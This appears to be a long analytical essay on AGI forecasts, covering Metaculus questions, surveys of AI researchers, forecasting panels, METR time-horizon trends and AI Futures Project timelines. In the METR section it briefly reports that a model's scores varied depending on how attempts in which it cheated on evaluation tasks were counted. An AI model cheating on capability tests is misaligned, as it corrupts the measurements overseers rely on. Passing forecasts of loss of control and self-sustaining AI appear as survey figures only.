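The main objection to the weak question is that a system could pass its tests and still be far from transformative. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* gives the example of fine-tuning GPT-5 on SAT maths, Winogrande and *Montezuma's Revenge*. One set of weights would handle all three, and the model could explain its answers, so it would count as unified. But the fine-tuning wouldn't make the model more capable overall, and would probably make it worse at unrelated tasks. The example leaves out the Turing test, which is harder to train for in this way, but a system could fool a judge without being able to run a research programme or a company.

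The strong question is less vulnerable to this objection, but Manifold users have bet on whether it is also too weak. The market resolves "yes" if its creator finds it absurd to call the winning system AGI. It stood at 76% in April 2026, although only a handful of people had traded.

Metaculus users seem to expect AGI to fall short of Cotra's transformative AI. On a linked question about how fast the world economy will be growing five years after AGI, the median answer is 7.4% a year, with a middle range of 3.4% to 11.6%. Cotra's definition requires the economy to double every two and a half years, which means growth of about 32% a year. Only 35 people had answered the question, though, so this is weak evidence.

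The opposite objection is that a minor test could delay resolution until long after AI has changed the world. Carlsmith's list of abilities that bring power includes research, hacking and persuasion, none of which requires a robot that can handle small screws. If Shulman is right that robots will lag behind software, AI could be doing most of the world's research while the strong question stays open because no robot has built a model car. The committee couldn't easily resolve the question sooner, because it still has to judge whether the system meets all four criteria.

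Both objections seem correct, and they affect the two questions differently. The weak question is more likely to resolve too early to be very informative about transformative AI, provided somebody runs the tests. The strong question could resolve too early or too late, depending on whether robotics keeps up with software.

### Criteria or title?

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and settles questions by the written text where it can. If nobody can establish what happened, it resolves the question as ambiguous. If the facts are clear but the text doesn't cover them, it annuls the question. Nobody receives a score in either case. A careful forecaster should therefore predict when AI will meet the written criteria, such as those involving Loebner judges and Atari games, and ignore the words "general AI" in the title.

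Many forecasters seem not to focus on the specific tests. Users can list factors they think will affect the date, and others vote on them. In October 2025 the list for the weak question included a Chinese war over Taiwan, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and whether AI agents could reliably complete long chains of steps. None of the leading factors mentioned any of the four tests. The votes are weak evidence, though, since one popular entry, with 22 votes, was about an AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna. The large shift between June and October 2026 also affected both questions, although their tests are quite different. General AI news explains this more easily than progress on the particular tests does.

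On the other hand, the weak question's median kept moving later through 2025 and early 2026 while AI systems improved quickly. That makes more sense if many users were waiting for an actual demonstration. The Community Prediction probably mixes two forecasts, one for the written tests and one for whatever each user means by AGI, and the published figures don't separate them.

In October 2026, the early end of the weak question's range was 23 September, a month in the past. Some of this probably comes from old forecasts that nobody has updated. But a past date can also be a reasonable forecast, because the official date is when the system first became public. A forecaster might think that a qualifying system already exists and that Metaculus will eventually say so. Such a forecast is partly about how Metaculus will rule. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complained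 that prediction markets and Metaculus constantly catch users out with their resolution criteria.

### After AGI: superintelligence and extinction

Another Metaculus question asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. On 26 October 2026 the median of 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, with a middle range of 8.45 to 117. The median had been 32.8 months a year earlier and 42.2 months in an undated reading from before the end of 2024. Adding the 28.1 months to the weak question's date would put superintelligence in early 2030, before the strong question's median date for AI that is general but not necessarily superintelligent. The most likely explanation is that different people answered the questions and the strong question's physical test makes its date later.

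On the same list, 168 forecasters give a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This is much lower than Carlsmith's estimate, but the Metaculus question leaves out permanent disempowerment and anything that happens after the five years. If superintelligence arrives ten years after weak AGI, which is about the upper end of the middle range, much of the danger could come after that period.

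The incentives are also unusually bad. Nobody will collect points for correctly predicting human extinction, so a user who cares only about the score should answer as though it can't happen. And a median can hide a large minority who disagree. If 100 of the 168 forecasters said 1% and the other 68 said 30%, the median would still be 1%, but the average would be about 13%. We can't tell from the published figure whether opinion is divided like this.

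### The record on AI questions

The Community Prediction does well overall. According to Metaculus, it beat 99.5% of entrants in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024 in an annual forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten. Its record on AI is weaker. Metaculus's analysis of 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI gives it a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and answering 50% every time earns 0.25. Across all subjects, the community's score is 0.127, according to a comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Its forecasts on AI were therefore better than answering 50% every time, but their score was closer to 0.25 than to 0.127.

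Metaculus argues that AI questions are probably harder than most. It also calculates that a perfectly calibrated community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time by bad luck. On 88 questions about dates and quantities, the community did much better. Its error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, while spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have given 0.172. But an even spread is easy to beat when the range is very wide.

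The analysis includes questions about funding, export bans, new laws and the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus concedes that a good record on these doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific AI question. The analysis could include only questions that had already resolved, so it doesn't measure how well the community forecasts events decades away.

Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. Yet two of the weak question's earlier medians, October 2025 and January 2026, have passed without the question resolving. Two missed medians don't prove much, but the contrast is what we would expect if AI was improving faster than people predicted while nobody had much reason to test it on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

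## What do surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels say?

Metaculus forecasts come from whoever is interested in the question, while other projects choose whom to ask. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, and the Forecasting Research Institute recruits AI specialists and superforecasters, who have top records in past forecasting tournaments. Most of these groups think AI will probably outdo people at nearly all mental work before 2100. But their median dates differ by half a century, and much of the difference comes from how the questions are worded.

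### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run its survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest results. Her team published it in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the newest figures are about two years old. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the team emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading outlets, such as the conferences NeurIPS and ICML. It received 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

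The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to judge what machines could do, whether or not anybody uses them. They are also asked to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime. "Every task" includes plumbing and surgery, so this standard is harder to meet than the virtual remote worker in Cotra's model.

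| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Year with a 50% chance that machines can do all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts calculates these dates by estimating a probability curve for each person from a few answers, combining the curves, and finding the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. The dates therefore aren't the answers of a typical respondent. Tom Adamczewski later reanalysed the 2023 data and released his code, so outsiders can check how much the dates depend on this procedure (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

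The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 12 years earlier in the fourteen months between the second and third surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical but widened its sample from two publication venues to six, which makes the two surveys harder to compare. The 2024 survey again used six venues, and the date still moved another five years earlier.

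*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, also reports a combined forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027.

### Every task, or every occupation?

Some respondents answered a different question, about when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2098, 56 years later than the equivalent date for high-level machine intelligence. In the 2022 survey, the gap was more than a century.

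The two dates seem incompatible. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts assigns questions at random, so the two groups should have similar beliefs about AI. Portfolio reports that the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, although the different definitions and formats may explain part of it.

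One plausible explanation is that people who read "every task" think about AI in general, whereas people who read "every occupation" look for the job that will take longest to automate. The occupation question encourages this because it starts with particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then asks respondents to name one they expect to be among the last automated.

A smaller change in wording also affects the forecasts. In 2022 AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and asked others how likely it was by a given year. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the first group's combined forecast put it 29 years away and the second group's put it 46 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

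It is therefore misleading to quote 2042 as the date AI researchers expect without also giving 2098. The changes between surveys are more informative than the dates, because AI Impacts has repeated the same questions with the same quirks. Both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024, and the gap between them shrank from 105 years to 56.

We also can't infer from the dates how quickly the world would change afterwards. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent to the 2016 survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance within 30 years. Only 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion, which Shulman also makes, was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely. Those answers are ten years old, and most respondents gave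 them before they had seen a useful language model, but they show that many AI researchers then expected human-level machines without expecting the feedback Shulman describes to follow quickly.

### Who replies?

Nine out of ten people did not answer the 2024 invitation, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. Critics disagree about the direction of any bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field, which would make the forecast dates too early. But Portfolio reports that the sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on. If researchers at those companies expect faster progress than academics do, the forecast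 dates are too late.

AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers responded to its 2023 survey at similar rates. This is reassuring about characteristics the team could look up for everyone it invited, but it can't show whether people who worry about AI, or who think the whole subject is silly, were more likely to respond. Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the survey's robustness because they misunderstand its method.

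Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards alarm. The article was responding to headlines about a 5% chance of human extinction. That figure was the median answer to a question that also covered similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2024 the median rose to 10%, and the average was about 18%. A biased sample might explain a high figure in one year but doesn't easily explain the increase unless the bias also grew.

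### The 2022 tournament

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, 169 people spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. The Institute counts 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, but Hadshar, who wrote up some of the results with the Institute, gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Taking part involved far more thought than filling in a survey. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally considered other teams' arguments. The organisers gave them incentives to forecast accurately and to explain their forecasts persuasively.

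The tournament's test for AGI was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that it existed. The superforecasters' median probabilities were 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The measure is odd because forecasters have to guess one philosopher's threshold as well as how fast the technology will progress. But unlike the Metaculus questions, it doesn't require an AI to complete specific tasks, such as assembling a model car or playing an Atari game.

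The superforecasters also forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's model. With their values, the model gives about a 3% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100. Linear interpolation between the last two figures puts the 50% mark in the late 2080s, compared with 2052 with Cotra's own inputs.

The superforecasters' direct answer for 2050 was almost the same as the model's, which is some evidence that they had a consistent picture of slow progress and weren't just picking low numbers. That picture was probably wrong, since Cotra's growth rates were already too low and the superforecasters' inputs produced even later dates. The tournament ended shortly before ChatGPT came out, so its AGI forecasts are now mainly useful as a test of how well careful outsiders could predict AI progress.

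### The expert panel of 2026

The Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), is due to run for three years. Every month it questions AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and it also surveys the public for comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth round, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

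For this round, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

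The date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. If that chance is included, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (62.5% of 80% is 50%). A newspaper that reports "experts expect AGI by 2050" therefore gives a date about seven years too early.

The definition also pushes the date later. An AI that beat excellent programmers, lawyers and scientists would not meet it if it couldn't match the best actuaries or air traffic controllers. Shulman's feedback needs AI that is good at AI research, so on his argument that feedback could be well advanced before most of the panel agreed that AGI existed.

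Still, the demanding definition can't explain the whole difference from the AI Impacts surveys. High-level machine intelligence is harder to achieve in most respects, because it includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people, yet the researchers' date for it was 2042. The panel gave a later date for the easier target, even though its members answered 16 months after the researchers and had seen more progress. Either the two groups believe different things, or the wording of the questions again explains much of the difference.

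The panel seems less conservative in its answer to another question from the same round. The Institute asked how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two add up to about a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040. Their medians for AGI imply only about a 20% chance by 2039 (25% of 80%). An average can only be roughly compared with medians, but many panelists seem to think that AI could transform the world before it meets the Institute's definition of AGI.

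On average, the 264 experts and superforecasters who had also answered this question in 2025 now expected a slightly larger impact. The experts' expected level rose by 0.2 and the superforecasters' by 0.4. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

The AGI question is also unusual because panelists forecast what other panelists will say, so somebody who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should give a later date. In its first report on the panel, the Institute presented answers to a similar question as direct probabilities of different rates of progress, although they were forecasts of other people's judgements. It corrected the text after readers complained, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. That question offered three scenarios for 2030 and no way to reject them all,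 so anyone who expected less progress than in the slowest scenario still had to choose it.

The experts also disagree widely. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved questions in mathematics. A quarter gave 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also notes that most forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting.

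### What has resolved so far

The best-known miss concerns the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's top secondary-school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Both groups thought it unlikely, but the experts' probability was nearly four times as high, which counts against the idea that superforecasters judge AI better because they have no stake in it.

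A single surprise wouldn't prove much, since people who make fifty forecasts of 2% should expect one of those events to happen. But later evidence points in the same direction. In spring 2026 the Institute asked its panel about METR's time horizon, which here means the length of software task that the best model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results at 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

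Respondents in the same round also forecast when a model would manage tasks of eight hours or more at that success rate. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. In 2022 the superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts about the Olympiad, but on this question they expected faster progress than the experts did. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or they may be quicker to extend a measured trend.

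In a 2026 post on the future of AI research, the Institute said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Todd likewise found that most people had forecast slower AI progress than occurred.

Forecasters have also expected some advances too early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gave even odds that within about six years a machine would fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes shop employee, but nobody had built one by 2022. They also expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and language models could do that about three years earlier. Two examples are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Shulman's expectation that robots will lag behind software.

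Most of the forecasts in the 2023 survey can't be judged yet. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. Today's coding agents look capable of building the website and fine-tuning the model, or close to it, so those two forecasts will probably prove too cautious or about right.

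### How far to trust them

The surveys' main advantage is breadth. Metaculus users who follow AI closely may already expect it to arrive soon, whereas AI Impacts writes to thousands of researchers who have shown no particular interest in forecasting. Yet even these researchers, as a group, give a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the 2040s. The panel adds superforecasters with a proven record on other subjects. It also collects participants' reasons (1.7 million words in its first report), so anyone who doubts a forecast can look for the assumption behind it.

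A forecasting record on elections and wars over the next year or so is little evidence of skill at forecasting AI in 2060, and no group has a record on events that far away. Publishing a paper on image recognition doesn't make somebody an expert on the future of surgery either. AI Impacts asks so many questions that it divides them between respondents to keep the survey to a reasonable length, so nobody can spend long on any one. The 56-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is what we would expect if many respondents had no settled view and worked one out while reading the question.

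Summaries can be more slanted than the reports they describe. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained that the Institute's post on an earlier round made superforecasters sound "bullish" about AI overtaking them at forecasting, when the full report was more cautious. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI, but its advice to read the full report is sound.

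The underestimates of AI progress in mathematics and software are a good reason to move these groups' near-term forecasts earlier. They are a weaker reason to move 2050 or 2098 by the same proportion, because those dates depend on the last occupation that AI masters, and the Olympiad tested something AI turned out to be good at. Forecasters who were wrong about Olympiad problems could still be right about when AI will be able to do a surgeon's job. The slowest occupation matters much less for Cotra's transformative AI or the research feedback that Shulman describes, so the panel's repeated underestimates of software progress count for more there.

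## What do measured trends in AI capabilities imply about dates?

The forecasting panel underestimated how fast METR's time horizon would grow, and many of the shortest recent forecasts rely on that measure. The panel was asked about the horizon at 80% success, but METR usually quotes it at 50%. At 50%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons keep growing at a rate METR has measured, models will reach 167 hours, a working month, between January 2027 and spring 2028, depending on the rate. But nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace programmers or researchers, so any date for that depends on further guesses.

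### How METR measures it

METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes the original study, in which METR paid people extra for speed or success, stopped them after eight hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times. One slow person affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary average. Ignoring the failures probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, since someone who needed nine hours wouldn't count.

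METR then runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times per task because a model can succeed once and fail the next time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, the curve is:

**Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)**

- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.
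- b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a human 12 hours. The model may finish them much sooner.

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50 minutes in early 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached nearly two hours. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, managed about five hours and 20 minutes on METR's updated tasks. Less than three months later, Opus 4.6 more than doubled that.

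### From 12 hours to a working month

The doubling time depends on which years and tasks METR includes. In the original study, it was 212 days (about seven months) for 2019 to 2025 and about four months from 2024 onwards. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, added longer tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Going from 12 to 167 hours takes 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | A working month reached |
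|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 26 months | April 2028 |
| 4 months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |

Each row uses a score of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of four months, models would reach the working month in July 2026 if the true score were 66 hours, and in October 2027 if it were 5.3 hours. Uncertainty about this one score therefore moves the date by about 15 months, as much as the choice between the fastest and slowest growth rates.

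Forecasters had a good argument for expecting a slowdown. From 2024, AI companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Once that spending takes up a large share of the computing budget, it can't keep growing faster than the budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, and Kokotajlo made much the same argument in December 2025.

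Cotra's experience suggests the opposite. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. She had started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. In March, Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her median was much too low. The long-run trend implied 16 hours by the end of the year, but the trend since 2024 implied 43, and the trend in 2025 alone implied 54. She now guessed that the true figure would exceed 100 hours, if it could still be measured. She thinks she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year alone, but one missed forecast is weak evidence for a general rule.

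### Where the measure stops working

METR's updated set contained only 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and only five of these had measured human completion times. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least once, including four on every attempt. Because there were so few tasks the model couldn't solve, METR had little evidence to distinguish a 12-hour horizon from a 60-hour one. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the updated set as "nearly saturated".

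Small choices in the analysis also matter more at the top of the scale. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered this to 12 after fixing a bug. In June 2026 it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Kokotajlo also points out that the curve can assign a shorter horizon to a model that improves on some tasks and gets no worse on others.

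Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. He found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This may have made progress before 2025 look faster than it was. It doesn't explain the fast growth since then, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was already over 30 minutes.

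METR tried to extend the scale in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present new tests of public models and warn in the full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker where the work required judgement. For instance, when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

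### From a trend to an automated coder

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extends METR's trend in time horizons to the level required for an automated coder, an AI that could replace a leading company's whole coding staff. That requirement is mostly a guess. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, measured at 80% success, from three years of human work to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four.

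In a simple extrapolation, changing the guesses for the required time horizon and the doubling time moves the date by about two years. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12 doublings, which at 5.5 months each gives autumn 2031. Reaching one working year would take 10.4 doublings, which at four months each gives autumn 2029.

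Kokotajlo's actual median in April was even earlier, in mid-2028, mainly because his version of the model assumes that successive doublings get easier. The reasoning is that if AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point, and steady exponential growth would never make it infinite. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with steady growth moved his forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034, or to 2030 with a four-month doubling time. The model also includes factors that METR's straight line leaves out, such as slower growth in computing power and AI's help with AI research.

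After the automated coder, the model tracks research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and experiments and to learn from the results. When AI matches the best human researcher at this, it becomes a superhuman AI researcher and the company no longer needs human ones. The last stage ends at superintelligence, which the model defines as AI that leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

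How long the last stage takes depends on whether each doubling of research speed comes faster than the one before, as in Shulman's argument. In the median case of the December 2025 version, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. Eli Lifland, another of the model's developers, gave a 30% chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and 60% within three.

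### How the group's dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

These medians come from very wide distributions. In December 2025 Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. With his inputs, the model's median was late 2030, but he added more than a year for data shortages and unnoticed mistakes. That was sensible, because fixing problems in the group's previous model had just moved its date by three to five years.

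By August, the group had decided that time horizons were a poor way to set the requirement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* instead uses coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method extrapolates the excess above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift was 2, that an automated coder would provide an uplift of 20, and that the excess doubles every five months. At that rate, the excess grows from 1 to 19 in 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028.

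But the current uplift is hard to measure. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's employees reported and a doubling time of 3.5 months give a date of May 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR trial, and his five-month doubling time give spring 2030. METR now considers that kind of trial unreliable, because some developers refuse to take part or withhold the tasks they expect AI to speed up.

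Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three extrapolations, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced those choices.

The August update also makes clear that the forecasts now assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or anyone else slowing it down. Earlier updates had been vague about this. A forecast of what will actually happen should give later dates if there is any real chance of a slowdown. Quoting the group's dates without this condition makes them sound more definite than they are.

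The November forecast came five days after METR published its investigation of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that if METR is right, AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by an amount the *AI 2027* scenario didn't reach until five months later. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz reports that they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not.

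Shorter forecasts were a reasonable response. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that progress would accelerate as it did. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but couldn't explain why it had lasted. Still, moving a median by three years, as Lifland did, puts a lot of weight on one report. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

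METR's November tests are also a reason for caution, because judgement is close to what is called research taste in the model. However, in August, Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste, but only on tasks with checkable answers.

### Cotra's and Greenblatt's dates

In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter. She also put the chance of AI better than the top human experts in every field at 5%, of AI that could survive and multiply without people at 2.5%, and of people permanently losing control of AI at 0.5%.

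Other forecasters told Cotra that the 10% seemed high. By March she thought it was about right, and wrote that for the first time she couldn't see any solid trend that ruled out automation soon. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, the automation doesn't appear to have happened, which is the most likely outcome if 10% was right.

Full automation is an arbitrary point on a scale, so Cotra has since defined three thresholds:

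- **Adequacy:** AI can make at least some progress in a field with no people involved. Farm machinery has never reached this point, because without people it would stand idle.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would slow the field more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would speed the field up. Chess has reached this point, since a human partner can only get in a computer's way.

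She applies each threshold to both AI research and AI production, which makes six milestones. AI production covers everything needed to build and run AI, from mines and power plants to chip factories. She wouldn't be very surprised if AI research had already reached adequacy. AI production has to reach adequacy first, then parity, then supremacy, but she thinks that once AI research no longer needs people, reaching the rest mainly requires deploying AI widely and building enough machines for it to operate.

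Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives forecasts for similar milestones in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

| Milestone | Cotra | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| AI research adequacy | Within a couple of years | – |
| AI research parity | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |
| AI research supremacy | Within a year of parity | – |
| AI production parity | Mid-2032 | Late 2034 |

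Greenblatt's last milestone is harder than Cotra's because it includes the ability to win wars. He gives a 30% chance of research parity by the end of 2028, and has raised his estimate for full automation by then from about 15% to about 26%. His standard for full automation is stricter than hers because it requires that firing everyone would slow progress by no more than about 5%.

His medians for research parity and for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects the step from parity to that level to take only about 1.75 years. The figures are consistent because each step has some chance of taking decades, and those long delays add up. Subtracting one median from the other therefore exaggerates how much time would probably pass between the two.

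These forecasts are from spring 2026 and may be out of date. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

An employer would not keep a programmer who failed half the time, so horizons at higher success rates matter too. If b is 1 in the curve above, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours, a 90% horizon of 80 minutes and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes. If horizons double every four months, the 99% horizon would take more than two years to reach 12 hours.

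Greenblatt thinks "reliability" is a slightly misleading word for this, because most of the variation is between tasks. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's long tasks every time and others never. If the failures fall on particular kinds of task, trying again won't help, but a company could learn to give AI only the work it does well. That depends on whether the company can recognise a failure in less time than the task would have taken.

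Greenblatt also relies on checking to explain why AI does so much better at some software tasks than at others. If an AI can write its own tests, it can keep fixing its program until the tests pass, so individual mistakes matter less. He estimated that for such tasks that need few new ideas, the 50% horizon was already between a month and several years in March 2026, about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks.

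He tried this on two projects that might take people three to 30 years of work. With an hour or two of written guidance and occasional reminders, the AI did what looked like three to 12 months of useful work, although the code was poor. On a hard AI research problem, it made only a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress, mainly because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

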